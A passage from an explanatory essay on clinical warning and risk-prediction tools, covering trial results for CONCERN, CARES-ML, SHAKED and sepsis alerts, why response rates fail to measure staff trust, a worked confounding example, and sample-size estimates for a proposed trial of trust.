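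| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Risk of death at any given time in the stay | 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis at any given time | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

The increase in transfers is the best evidence of how staff responded to the warnings. Clinicians who took the warnings seriously would move some patients to intensive care sooner, and fewer patients might then die. If deaths had not fallen, the increase in transfers could have looked like a sign that patients were getting worse.

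A fall of about a third in the risk of death is a remarkably large effect for showing staff a coloured circle. Random assignment makes the result much more credible than a comparison between responders and non-responders would be. However, the researchers assigned units rather than patients, and units can differ in their staff and patients in ways that statistical adjustment does not fully remove. Repeating the trial in other hospitals would show whether the effect is that large.

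The trial does not show whether trust helps patients, because everyone in the CONCERN units could see the circle whether or not they trusted it. Some nurses may have had little trust in the software but found that a yellow circle made it easier to persuade a doctor to come. Since the score partly reflects the nurse's own worry, it could have helped by making that worry known to people who would otherwise not have heard about it.

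### Thirty days: a surgical risk score in Singapore

Staff may accept a 30-day forecast and still have little use for it. Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML before operations to estimate the chance that a patient will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it at the hospital's clinic for patients awaiting surgery.

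Staff thought the score was promising for ambiguous cases but of limited value in routine ones, where it added little to their own judgement. They also lacked clear instructions about what to do with a result, so checking the score became more about following procedure than caring for patients. Users also raised doubts about trusting the score, because they could not see how it worked and had little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

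Unclear roles and professional hierarchy made it uncertain who was responsible for acting. This could also happen with a forecast made before surgery. The nurse who sees a high score in the clinic may be unable to reserve an ICU bed or postpone the operation, and the surgeon who can do so may never see the score. A bedside alarm at least sounds near someone responsible for the patient at that moment.

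Interviews cannot show how often a score changed a decision, or whether patients benefited. But the complaint about routine cases is to be expected with a reasonably good model, since most of its forecasts will match what experienced staff already think. Such a tool might be more useful if it flagged only patients whose score differs greatly from the clinician's own estimate.

### A tool that doctors used less as the shift went on

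Doctors can also neglect a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy or horizon. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of 1,138 emergency patients in which one of two parallel units had access to SHAKED, a decision-support system that runs on several large language models. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

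Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. Suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift. The odds are then 1.5, and they shrink as follows:

after four hours: 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, a chance of 29%

after eight hours: 1.5 × 0.72⁸ ≈ 0.11, a chance of 10%

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but the waiting room may also have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have been finishing work on patients for whom they had already used the tool. A change in trust probably doesn't explain the hourly pattern, since trust would have to fall during each shift and recover before the next. Lost trust could more easily explain the fall over four weeks, but the novelty may also have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the advice, though appropriate, seldom told them anything new.

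They still used the tool, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept it for decisions where it seemed worth the effort. However, doctors have to ask SHAKED for advice, whereas an ICU warning appears automatically. Tired staff might therefore ignore fewer warnings than these figures imply, or might dismiss them without reading them.

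### Why a response rate does not measure trust

Researchers have counted very different things as a response.

| Tool | What counted as a response | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotension Prediction Index (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Staff gave treatment after an alarm | About half of alarms |
| TREWS | A prescriber evaluated the alert | 89% of alerts |
| TREWS | A prescriber confirmed sepsis | About 34% of alerts |
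| Penn's sepsis alert | A nurse said it changed care | 30% of nurses |
| Penn's sepsis alert | A prescriber said it changed care | 9% of prescribers |
| SHAKED | A doctor opened the tool | Fell from 68% to 30% |

The response rate to TREWS alerts is 89% if it includes people who looked at the alert and disagreed, and 34% if it does not. Neither figure measures trust, because a prescriber may evaluate an alert in response to repeated software prompts, and a low confirmation rate may be correct if most of the patients flagged do not have sepsis.

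Suppose 35 of every 100 alerts are right. Out of 100 alerts, one unit confirms 35, of which 30 are right, and another confirms 60, of which 32 are right. The second unit has a far higher response rate, but it confirms only two more correct alerts than the first, along with 23 more wrong ones. A manager who rewarded units for responding would encourage overreliance.

Staff who believe a warning may still be unable to act on it. In the studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed, heavy workloads, too few nurses and doctors, and slow laboratory results delayed sepsis treatment. Nurses often had to wait for a doctor's order. A hospital could raise its response rate without changing trust in the software by letting nurses start the first steps of a protocol. HYPE's two-minute request and the researcher in the theatre may have worked in much the same way.

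### Why patients may do better when staff respond

The lower death rate after prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts may be partly due to earlier treatment, but the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed quickly may also have had better prospects from the start. Sepsis is easier to recognise in a patient with a fever and an obvious chest infection than in someone with liver failure and advanced cancer, who is also more likely to die.

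In this invented example, a prompt response has no effect on anyone's survival.

| Patients with sepsis | Prompt response | Deaths | No prompt response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a clear presentation (10% die) | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 with a complicated illness (20% die) | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 80 (13.3%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

Mortality was 4.2 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors responded promptly, even though the response had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, which would remove this difference if the records fully captured illness, but they may not. A doctor at the bedside sees things that nobody records, and a busy ward can both delay the response and worsen the care that follows.

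Such a comparison can also understate the benefit of warnings. If nurses hurry to the patients who look worst, those patients will die more often despite the quick response, and the warnings will seem useless or even harmful. Without knowing which bias is stronger, nobody can tell whether the comparison exaggerates or understates the benefit.

*Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, a paper on chest surgery, points out that patients in the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues had less hypotension in the episodes where clinicians intervened after an alarm. The paper takes this as evidence that a monitor's benefit depends on how clinicians respond to it. But clinicians have more time to intervene when blood pressure falls slowly, and a slow fall may be milder anyway. Only the comparison between the randomised groups avoids this problem, and it showed no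 difference.

### A trial of trust itself

The trials so far have compared a forecast with no forecast. To learn whether greater trust helps patients, researchers could extend the test proposed earlier from individual clinicians to whole hospital units. Only staff in randomly chosen units would hear about a colleague's good experience with the tool. Every unit would have the same software, alarm threshold, treatment protocol and number of staff. The hospital should do this only with a tool that has already proved accurate on its own patients, since otherwise it would be encouraging staff to trust something unsafe.

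Researchers would measure trust with a short questionnaire before and after, and count how often staff checked, prepared or treated after a warning. They would separate correct warnings from wrong ones. To do this, they would use a further set of units with hidden forecasts to estimate how many events would have happened without a response. Above all, they would compare all patients in one set of units with all patients in the other, whether or not anyone responded to a warning.

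If staff trusted the warnings more but did not respond to them more often, something other than trust would be the obstacle, such as workload or a lack of authority. If they did respond more often but patients did no better, the problem would lie in either the warnings or the treatments. Patients could do worse if staff followed more wrong warnings, so the trial would also have to count unnecessary antibiotics, excessively high blood pressure and delays in other patients' care.

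Such a trial would have to be very large if its main outcome were death. Suppose 15% of patients with a warning die, a response lowers that risk by 1.5 percentage points, and the colleague's endorsement raises the response rate from 50% to 70%. The death rate would then fall by only 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3 points. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference gives

patients per group ≈ 16 × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 227,000

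and randomising whole units would push the number higher. The CONCERN trial covered about 61,000 stays in a year, and many of those patients would never have had a high score.

Minutes of low blood pressure would be a more practical outcome. If a response saved ten minutes on average, and patients' totals varied with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the endorsement would save an average of two minutes per patient, and about 3,600 patients per group would be enough before allowing for randomisation by unit. A few large ICUs could enrol that many. But the trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues does not show that guiding treatment by such an alarm protects the kidneys, so researchers who chose the smaller trial would still need separate evidence that those two minutes matter to patients.
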